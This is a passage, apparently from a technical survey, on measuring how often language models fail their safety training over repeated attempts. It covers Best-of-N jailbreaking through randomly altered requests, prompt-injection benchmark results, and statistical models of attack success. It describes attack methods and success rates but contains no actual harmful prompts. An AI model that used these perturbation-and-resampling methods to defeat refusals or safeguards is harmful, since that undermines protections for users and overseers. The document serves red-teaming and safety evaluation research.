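A developer who knows that a prompt fails can train the model on it, which may stop the failure. Kim and colleagues suggest training on the numbers that cause errors, but they did not test this. The strongest evidence among these studies comes from Cai and colleagues, who looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning.

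The improvement extended to problems outside the training set. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k they tried. In both cases, the model learned from successful examples supplied by an outside source, where its own attempts had nearly all failed.

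Safety training is easier to start, because a developer can usually write a refusal instead of waiting for the model to produce one. It also helps somewhat on prompts that were not in the training data. Qwen's developers could not have trained on Biroli's noisy versions of harmful requests, yet the typical failure probability on them fell from about one half to about one in 80. But training had almost no effect on some requests. If the fitted distribution is right, the judge still flags more than 40% of the outputs for about one request in 40.

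## Best-of-N jailbreaking: varying the prompt compared with resampling it

When a model refuses a harmful request and complies on a later attempt, the wording may have changed, or the model may have drawn a different sample. Hughes and colleagues compared these two sources of variation by altering requests on every attempt and, separately, by resending them unchanged. They tested models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison still shows how much each source can add to the success rate.

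### The experiment

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Hughes and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and made up to 10,000 attempts at each, stopping at the first success. For each attempt, they made new random changes to the surface form of the request, kept its meaning recognisable, and sampled one output at temperature 1. The attack success rate at N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

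GPT-4o classified the outputs, and the researchers then read every output it had flagged. They counted an output as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. They did this check only after the attempts had stopped. If a false positive had ended the attempts at a request, they counted that request as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. The published rates for 10,000 attempts are therefore probably a little low.

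Those rates were 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest rate of the eight models. A single attempt at each unaltered request had succeeded for only one request (0.6%) with Claude and for none with Gemini. Claude's rate rose from 0.6% to 78% both because the researchers altered the requests and because they made thousands more attempts.

### With and without alteration

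Hughes and colleagues also sent each original request 500 times at temperature 1, to separate the effect of varying the prompt from the effect of resampling it. They report the results as ratios, and the middle column of this table is calculated from those ratios.

| Model | 500 altered attempts | 500 unaltered attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | about 19% | 3.5 |
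| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | about 2.5% | 22 |

The paper's text gives 56% and a ratio of 22 for GPT-4o, and 68% and a ratio of 3.5 for Claude. But its detailed cost figures give 66.0% for GPT-4o and 56.6% for Claude at 500 attempts, so the text probably swaps the two names. The table above switches them back.

Resampling unaltered requests exposed some failures that a single attempt missed, but altering the requests exposed many more. With Gemini, one unaltered attempt per request succeeded on none of the 159 requests, 500 unaltered attempts per request succeeded on about 11, and 500 altered attempts per request succeeded on about 37. With Claude, the numbers were 1, about 4 and about 90. The requests that Claude answered well in all 500 unaltered attempts could still have failed eventually without alteration, because 500 good answers in a row only suggest that p(x) is below about 0.6%.

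The figures for altered requests are probably too high, though. To estimate success at 500 attempts, Hughes and colleagues shuffled the record of up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A request that first succeeded on attempt 1,000 then counts as half a success at 500, while one that first succeeded on attempt 250 still counts in full, which raises the average. A rough correction, based on how fast the published rates rise between 250 and 1,000 attempts, gives 15% for Gemini, 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude. Altering the request would then still have been more effective than resending it, by factors of about 2, 3 and 19, but the margin is smaller for all three models.

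### What the alterations add

Hughes and colleagues suggest that altering a request helps because it increases the entropy of the outputs. That may be true, but in this design it can only help by raising the average probability of failure. Let q be the average of p(x) over all altered versions of one request. Each attempt draws a new version and one output, so it succeeds with probability q, and the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

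1 − (1 − q)^N

When the request is resent unaltered, p(x) replaces q. Altering the request therefore works better than resending it only if q, the average failure probability across altered versions, is higher than p(x). A q of 0.01 gives the same result whether the model fails 1% of the time on every version or always fails on one version in 100 and never on the rest.

Those two possibilities would produce very different results if a tester picked one altered version at random and sent it 500 times. The table compares that design with the one Hughes and colleagues used. Both rows have a q of 0.01. The second uses a failure rate of 46% because a successful altered prompt worked again that often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 1.

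| Altered versions of one request | New version for each of 500 attempts | One random version sent 500 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every version fails 1% of the time | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| One version in 46 fails 46% of the time, the rest never | 99.3% | 2.2% |

Hughes and colleagues drew only one output from each new version of a prompt, so their main experiment cannot distinguish the rows. The 46% repeat rate suggests that Claude was closer to the second row, since nearly half of the requests that eventually succeeded took more than 100 attempts. Biroli later drew several outputs from each version, which can measure the difference directly, but tested only open models of moderate size.

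The researchers also looked for patterns in the successful alterations. They found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the requests, and models given lists of successful and unsuccessful versions could not tell them apart. A developer would therefore have trouble describing the prompts that cause failures well enough to patch them as a group.

The requests had a more consistent effect. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by how many attempts each took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Rankings from repeat runs on GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so changing the model altered the order only somewhat more than rerunning the experiment did. A single result therefore depends on the request, the altered version and the sample, and the last two vary together.

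The experiment shows that these models' safety training was sensitive to superficial changes. It does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. People make typing errors, but they do not send randomly altered text in the proportions the researchers chose, so q is an average over a distribution of prompts that no real group of users produces.

### When repeated attempts are copies

The formula above assumes that every attempt is a new draw. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one of their own experiments broke this assumption. They had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software picks. The outputs differed only through the effects of batching, so the 100 attempts were near copies of a single attempt. Nothing looked wrong because every output was genuine.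 The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole set of experiments.

As a simple check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct outputs for each request by N and taking the median over all requests. In their main repaired experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1. A low value can be legitimate, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same stock refusal every time.

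A high value does not prove independence either. The 80 different texts about Richard Feynman, for example, all began identically. If a model refuses in its first few words, its outputs could differ later and still all contain the same refusal. A temperature above 0 also does not guarantee variety if the seed is fixed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists a temperature of 0.8 and a seed of 0 for two of the models in its main benchmark. Those settings help others reproduce a result, but a tester who wants repeated samples of one prompt would have to change the seed.

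The variation can also come from a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested one in which the model judges a request and answers it in the same output, so each attempt gets a new judgement. On Gemma-2-9B, this defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but 12 of 100 requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but just 10 requests ever succeeded. The first defence therefore let through about 20 attempts across 12 requests, while the classifier let through about 440 across 10. The first defence's failures are much closer to sampling-space rarity, and its better average gives little protection against someone who can try 100 times.

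### Repeated attempts on current models

How attacks rank after one attempt is also a poor guide to how they rank after more. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, Hughes and colleagues' method had a lower success rate than another attack after one attempt but a higher one after more. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares attacks with equal numbers of attempts, also found that the ranking can reverse when that number changes.

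Few developers publish such figures for their own models. The technology news site VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four companies had released by mid-2026. Anthropic gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score. Google and Meta reported no results for repeated attempts.

These tests measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it. This differs from complying with a harmful request that the user makes openly, so these rates can't be compared with those from 2024 to measure progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the other results, which come from a newer benchmark and stop at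 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

Among other companies' models on the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs, so its true rate on these attacks could easily be a third as high or twice as high. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, so the result is also one release old.

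All these rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan, which runs the benchmarks, also held a three-week public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, about a tenth of its one-attempt rate in the table. The older benchmark used attacks chosen for their strength, whereas competitors submitted weak attempts as well as strong ones. The competition also counted an attack as successful only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user, which would lower the rate further.

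The newer benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic's system card therefore includes results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The safeguard in the next table inspects what an agent reads and flags hidden instructions. All three models used extended thinking.

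| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguard | Scenarios with a success, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the safeguard removed more than three quarters of the successes but protected only two more scenarios completely. It made failures less frequent in almost every scenario without eliminating them, so an attacker who kept trying could still succeed. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In a separate computer-use test, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1.

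The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier flags as a possible cybersecurity risk. In the coding test without the safeguard, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from its answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier did not divide the requests at random, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others. For someone using the product, p(x) depends on the classifier and both models.

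For open misuse, which is closer to what Hughes and colleagues tested, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found large differences between companies. It searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether it combined techniques at random or with expert guidance. This is good evidence that reliable methods have become harder to find on some models. But a method that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is far below the threshold, so the search would not count the failures that repeated sampling exposes.

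## Why success over many attempts looks like a power law

Repeated attempts at harmful requests succeed more slowly than simple probability seems to predict. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.05, that chance is 60% after 10 attempts, 0.6% after 100 and about 5 in 10²³ after 1,000. The decline is exponential because each extra attempt multiplies the chance by 1 − p. Yet in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, half of the 159 requests had still failed on Gemini 1.5 Pro after 10,000 attempts each.

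The average over requests looked more like a power law. In a power law, a quantity is proportional to N^(−b) for a fixed exponent b, so each tenfold increase in N divides the quantity by the same number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, ask how the average can follow a power law if each request follows an exponential. They found the same pattern in data from Brown and colleagues, whose models had attempted 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each.

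Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate. This is close to the share of requests on which every attempt has failed, but only when that share is small. It is 0.105 when the share is 10% and 0.69 when the share is 50%. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the jailbreaking data include 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. With an exponent of 0.31, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the negative logarithm.

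### How exponential curves add up

The power law appears because requests differ in p. Suppose half the requests have a p of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on. The table gives the share of requests still unbroken, with shares below 0.001% listed as 0%.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | All requests | If every request had the average p, 0.053 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
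| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 16% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 8% | 0% |

The number of unbroken requests in each group falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But each group is half as large as the one before it, and its requests are a tenth as likely to break on each attempt. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore breaks one more group and halves the total number of unbroken requests, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. For nearly all the requests still unbroken after N attempts, the chance p of breaking on each attempt is around 1/N or less.

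*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short general derivation. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p. Then

unbroken share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, only small values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) near zero, where C is a constant. Substituting z = Np gives

unbroken share ≈ C N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

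The remaining integral, which mathematicians call the gamma function Γ(b), does not contain N. The number of attempts therefore enters only through N^(−b).

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on f, the curve falls as N^(−b) if and only if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). When b is 1, the density levels off at a positive value near zero. When b is below 1, as in all the jailbreaking fits, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, which means that many requests are very hard to break.

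If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then f(p) = 1 and the unbroken share is exactly ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1). Half the requests are unbroken after one attempt, 10% after 9 and 1% after 99. The ratio of successive shares is (N + 1)/(N + 2), so after N failed attempts the next one succeeds with probability 1/(N + 2) on average. This probability falls from 1/2 on the first attempt to 1/101 on the hundredth. Each request's p stays the same, but requests with a high p tend to be broken early, so those that remain mostly have a low p.

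Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted individual requests and problems, and report that each curve falls exponentially. This is weak evidence, because their estimator uses only the number of successes, not their order, and so produces a nearly exponential curve almost automatically when N is well below the total number of attempts. The jailbreaking data are also less informative than the mathematics data, because Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request once it had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the jailbreaking attempts were made in batches of 60 and were not fully independent. The argument for exponential curves therefore depends mainly on the independence of separate samples.

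The mathematics does not require real requests to have a power-law density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose items with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a power law than a messier curve. The exponent depends on the set of requests as well as the model, so a tester could lower it by adding many requests that the model almost never answers.

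### When the hardest request breaks

One model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its unbroken share fell faster than any power of N, and every request broke within the limit of 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that its success probabilities had no tail of values near zero. The uniform case changes in the same way if p is spread evenly between 0.001 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The unbroken share is then 0.999^N/(N + 1), which is within 10% of the power law for the first hundred attempts but falls to 37% of the power-law value after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

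Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report this change on several models and give a general formula for it:

unbroken share ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

ν describes how many requests lie close to the minimum failure probability, and μ is approximately that minimum when it is small. If some requests have a failure probability p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and the power law continues indefinitely. Without adversarial text in the prompt, the curves for Halder and colleagues' Llama and OLMo models followed a power law. Adding text optimised by an automated attack introduced the exponential factor. Under attack, a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from it. They conclude that a strong attack on a weaker model leaves even the safest prompts with some minimum chance of failure.

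Biroli attributes the curve's turn from a power law to an exponential to the fact that any finite list of requests has a hardest one. The average over P requests is a sum of P exponentials, each divided by P, and the slowest-decaying term eventually dominates. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then about (1 − p)^N/P, where p is the chance that a single attempt at the hardest request succeeds. The curve turns exponential even if a longer list would have contained harder requests and continued the power law.

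The two explanations predict different results on longer lists. If the model has a minimum failure probability, the turn should come after about the same number of attempts however many requests the tester uses. If the length of the list causes the turn, the turn should come later on longer lists. Biroli computed the curve for random subsets drawn from 400 requests and found that the turn came later as the subsets grew. This is good evidence that list length explains the turn in those data, but Biroli's attack added random noise to the prompt. Halder and colleagues used optimised text, which Biroli's model does not cover. An optimised attack could both raise p on every request and leave a true minimum, and only testing longer lists under the same attack would distinguish the two explanations.

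The judge can also create a minimum success rate, because its false flags accumulate over many attempts. Something like this happened with Biroli's main judge on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For the 20 hardest requests, people checked 97 outputs that this judge had flagged and a stricter judge had passed, and found only two harmful. The hardest request began to dominate after about 111 attempts when the main judge scored the outputs. With the stricter judge, this had not happened after 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's fitted model predicts it at about 20,000. The early exponential turn for Qwen therefore came largely from the main judge's mistakes.

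Halder and colleagues used one automatic judge for their results across Llama and OLMo models. If the judge made errors at a constant rate, the curves without adversarial text would have bent too, so judge errors are unlikely to fully explain the bend. They could still contribute if the judge makes more errors on the strange outputs that optimised text can produce.

### Beta or log-normal

Even before the hardest request takes over, researchers disagree about whether the curve is a power law at all. The disagreement is about how p varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(b−1) (1 − p)^(c−1). The two parameters b and c can make it flat, lopsided or concentrated near either end, and the uniform distribution is the case b = c = 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over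 a Beta distribution has an exact answer:

unbroken share = Γ(b + c) Γ(c + N) / (Γ(c) Γ(b + c + N))

For large N this approaches a constant times N^(−b), so b is the exponent of the power law. The paper uses b = 0.4 and c = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average p of 9%. With these values, the unbroken share is 26% after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

The paper's method, SABER, counts the successes in a modest number of attempts at each request, fits a Beta distribution to those counts and uses it to predict the success rate over more attempts. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already applied the same kind of fit to problem-solving, with a number of attempts that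 could vary between problems.

Biroli instead assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. If a request's resistance is defined as the negative logarithm of p, the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with a resistance above about log N. Under a Beta distribution, the number of requests beyond a given resistance falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in resistance, which produces a fixed exponent. Under a log-normal distribution, that factor grows, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks a larger share of the remaining requests than the one before. The exponent therefore keeps growing, eventually roughly in proportion to log N.

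An exponent that rises at first does not rule out a power law. In the uniform case, the local exponent, meaning the steepness of the curve at N attempts on logarithmic scales, is N/(N + 1). It rises from 0.5 at one attempt to 0.91 at ten, then levels off towards 1. An exponent that keeps rising long afterwards does count against a power law, and Biroli found this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Attempts | Main judge | Stricter judge | Log-normal model fitted to the stricter judge |
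|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

No single request made up more than half of the unbroken share before 5,000 attempts, so the hardest request cannot explain the rise. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a larger increase, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. This is weaker evidence because, under the main judge, the hardest request came to make up most of the unbroken share in that range.

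### Predicting 10,000 attempts from 100

Biroli tested the two distributions by fitting them to results from 100 noisy versions of each request, then using the fits to predict a separate run with 10,000 versions. The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share. An error of 0.09 means a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.2, and 0.29 means a factor of almost 2.

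| Model | Labels | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Main judge | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Stricter judge | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Main judge | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Stricter judge | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Biroli's full model has five parameters, but only two matter much for this test, the average resistance and its spread. The Beta distribution also has two, so extra flexibility doesn't explain why the log-normal model was more accurate. The log-normal model also had the lower error, 0.11 against 0.19, on 200 requests from a different test set when the main judge labelled the outputs. With the stricter labels, many of those requests never succeeded, and all the methods were about equally accurate.

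This result is compatible with SABER's good predictions at 1,000 attempts. On the 3B model, the two distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only once fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests remained unbroken, which is less than half a request out of 400. An error there can be large on a logarithmic scale but negligible in percentage points, which SABER's developers used to measure their error. The choice of distribution matters more on the 7B model, where 25 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts, according to the stricter judge. Being wrong about that share by a factor of 1.7 would shift the predicted success rate by several percentage points.

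The evidence for the log-normal model comes from a narrow set of experiments. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models had the run of 10,000. The fitted constants also depend heavily on the judge. Under the stricter judge, the average resistance of the 3B model rises from 3.07 to 6.53, which lowers the failure probability of a typical request from about 5% to 0.15%. The log-normal model extrapolates better under both judges, which is a stronger finding than any of the constants.

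*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a more basic limit on every such forecast. Counts from n attempts per task determine the average curve up to n attempts but generally not beyond, even with an unlimited number of tasks. For example, if p is uniform, the unsolved share after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), which stays a power law however large N gets. The paper constructs a finite list of values of p that gives exactly the same distribution of counts after 64 attempts, but whose curve eventually becomes exponential. So testing more tasks with the same number of attempts each cannot settle whether a curve will stay a power law.

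Just beyond the data, the uncertainty can be small or very large. In the uniform example, the counts from 64 attempts put the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts between 0.091% and 0.111%. Singh and Singh reanalysed the data from Brown and colleagues, treating each set of problems as large enough to remove chance errors from the counts. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the results of 16 attempts per problem were compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

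They then compared forecasts from a Beta distribution, fitted to 64 attempts, with estimates from the full 10,000.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |

The first three forecasts are somewhat too high, but the last is too low by a factor of about 200 because of one of the 127 GSM8K problems. Llama-3-70B solved that problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, and solved every other problem in more than a fifth of attempts. The hard problem has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which contributes 0.21% to the average failure rate over the 127 problems and accounts for all of it. A smooth Beta distribution with almost all its weight at high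 values puts too little weight on a single, unusually hard problem. A log-normal distribution is also smooth, so it could underestimate the failure rate for the same reason.

### Varying the prompt and the sample separately

We can't tell from the shape of these curves whether a given success came from an unusual prompt or an unusual sample. When each attempt uses a new version of the request, as in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, p in the formulas above is the average over versions. A power law is therefore evidence that requests differ from one another, but we can't use it to measure how much the versions of one request differ.

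Biroli separates the two by drawing N versions of each request and M outputs from each version. If p now stands for the failure probability of one exact version, the attack success rate is

average over requests of 1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N

If every version of a request has a p of 0 or 1, then (1 − p)^M equals 1 − p whatever M is, so resampling a version adds nothing. If all versions have the same p, the expression in brackets is (1 − p)^M and the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^(NM), so only the total number of outputs, NM, matters. These are cases A and B applied to the versions of one request.

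The next table gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 outputs for three requests, each with an average failure probability of 1%.

| Versions of the request | 100 versions, 1 output each | 10 versions, 10 outputs each | 1 version, 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version fails 1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One version in 10 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 63% | 49% | 10% |
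| One version in 100 always fails, the rest never | 63% | 10% | 1% |

In principle, two outputs per version are enough to tell the requests apart. If p is a version's failure probability and q is the average of p over versions, the chance that both outputs from a randomly chosen version are good is (1 − q)² + Var(p). Subtracting (1 − q)² from this chance gives the variance between versions, and dividing that variance by q(1 − q) gives the within-prompt correlation for the request.

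For a typical request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fitted values that Biroli reports imply an average failure probability of 4.9% and a within-prompt correlation of about 0.11. A version of the request that has failed once would fail on 15% of further outputs, three times the average rate. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 outputs from one randomly chosen version is about 22%. That chance would be 95% if every version either always or never failed, and less than one in a million if every version had the same failure probability. The fitted value lies between these extremes, so both input-space and sampling-space rarity are present in the same request.

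The mathematics of this section also applies to the versions of a single request, since they form a small population. If a tester samples one random version M times, the chance of seeing no failure falls roughly as a power of M, because some versions have a p close to zero. If the tester instead draws N new versions of the same request, that chance falls exponentially in N.

Biroli also found direct evidence that the differences between versions come from the input. A linear formula, applied to the model's internal state at the last token of the noisy prompt, before the model had produced any output, explained 69% of the variance in the logarithm of p between versions of the same request. Shifting the noise slightly in the direction that the formula associated with failure raised the average failure rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Random shifts,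 even larger ones, had almost no effect.

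## How deployment queries differ from evaluation sets

Researchers chose the prompts used to measure the curves for repeated attempts, but users choose the prompts after release. A test can then misjudge the model because of scale or distribution shift, which Jones and colleagues distinguish. The scale differs because a test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the deployed model answers billions. Distribution shift means that users send other kinds of prompts, or the same kinds in different proportions. A bigger test narrows the gap in scale but does not correct for distribution shift.

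### Scale

Suppose a model always fails on one type of prompt, which makes up 1 query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic has about a 90% chance of including none of that type (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). At a billion queries a day, the model would fail on that type about 100,000 times a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University.

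| Frequency of the type | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Chance that 100,000 prompts miss it | Arrivals per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 1,000 |

Missing one rare type matters little if there are few of them, but there may be thousands. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their combined share of traffic during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

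chance that the next query is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of queries seen)

If we remove one of the n queries at random, the rest include none of its type only if that type occurred exactly once in the sample. The share of queries whose type occurred once therefore estimates the chance that a query's type is absent from a sample of n − 1 others. If type i has frequency fᵢ, the expected number of types seen once is the sum of n fᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of fᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(n−1), which is exactly the probability that a query is of a new type after n − 1 draws.

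For example, suppose half of all queries are spread evenly over 100 common types and the other half over 5,000 rare ones, so that each rare type has a frequency of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 queries will contain about 456 types that occur once, nearly all of them rare. Without knowing how many rare types exist, the tester can divide 456 by 1,000 to estimate that 46% of traffic comes from types missing from the sample, which matches the true share.

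The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If every exact wording is its own type, nearly every long prompt occurs once and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate also assumes independent draws. Suppose a script sent 200 of the 1,000 queries from one template, people sent the other 800, and 400 of the people's queries were of types seen only once. The estimate would be 40%, but the right figure for people's queries would be 50%.

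A developer can use the same reasoning to predict how much patching will help. The number of prompt types that produced exactly one failure in a sample of traffic, divided by the number of queries, estimates the failure rate from types that have not failed yet. Suppose a million queries produce 100 failures, 60 from a few types that failed repeatedly and 40 from types that failed once each. If the developer fixes every type that failed and nothing else changes, about 40 failures per million will remain. If all 100 failures came from different types instead, about 100 per million would remain. This works for both kinds of failure because the developer only has to count failures by type, without knowing whether each prompt fails every time.

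### What people send

Shift is harder to measure because companies rarely publish their users' prompts. Researchers have mostly relied on two public logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a website where visitors could try chatbots and compare them.

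| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Most common topic | Coding and software | Writing (62% of a sample) |
| Turns in English | 78% | 53% |
| Average length of a user's message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 3% | 6% |

Such differences can considerably change a measured failure rate. If a model failed on 0.1% of English prompts and 1% of all others, its failure rate would be 0.30% with the first log's mix of languages and 0.52% with the second's. Sampling more prompts from either log would only make the estimate for that log more precise.

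Both logs have oddities that come from how people reached the chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, often starting with hostile or explicit prompts. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing the logs, shows a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry questions in the LMSYS data. Zheng and colleagues warn that their topics may not reflect real use, partly because some clusters consist of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found huge spikes of non-conversational traffic in a later, larger version of WildChat, and discarded everything from September 2024 onwards.

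Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80%, while programming was a small share. By contrast, software development was the leading use of Claude when Anthropic analysed conversations in 2024 with Clio, a tool that groups and summarises chats so that nobody has to read them. Even a company's own figures can leave out much of its traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI says the data probably understate technical use.

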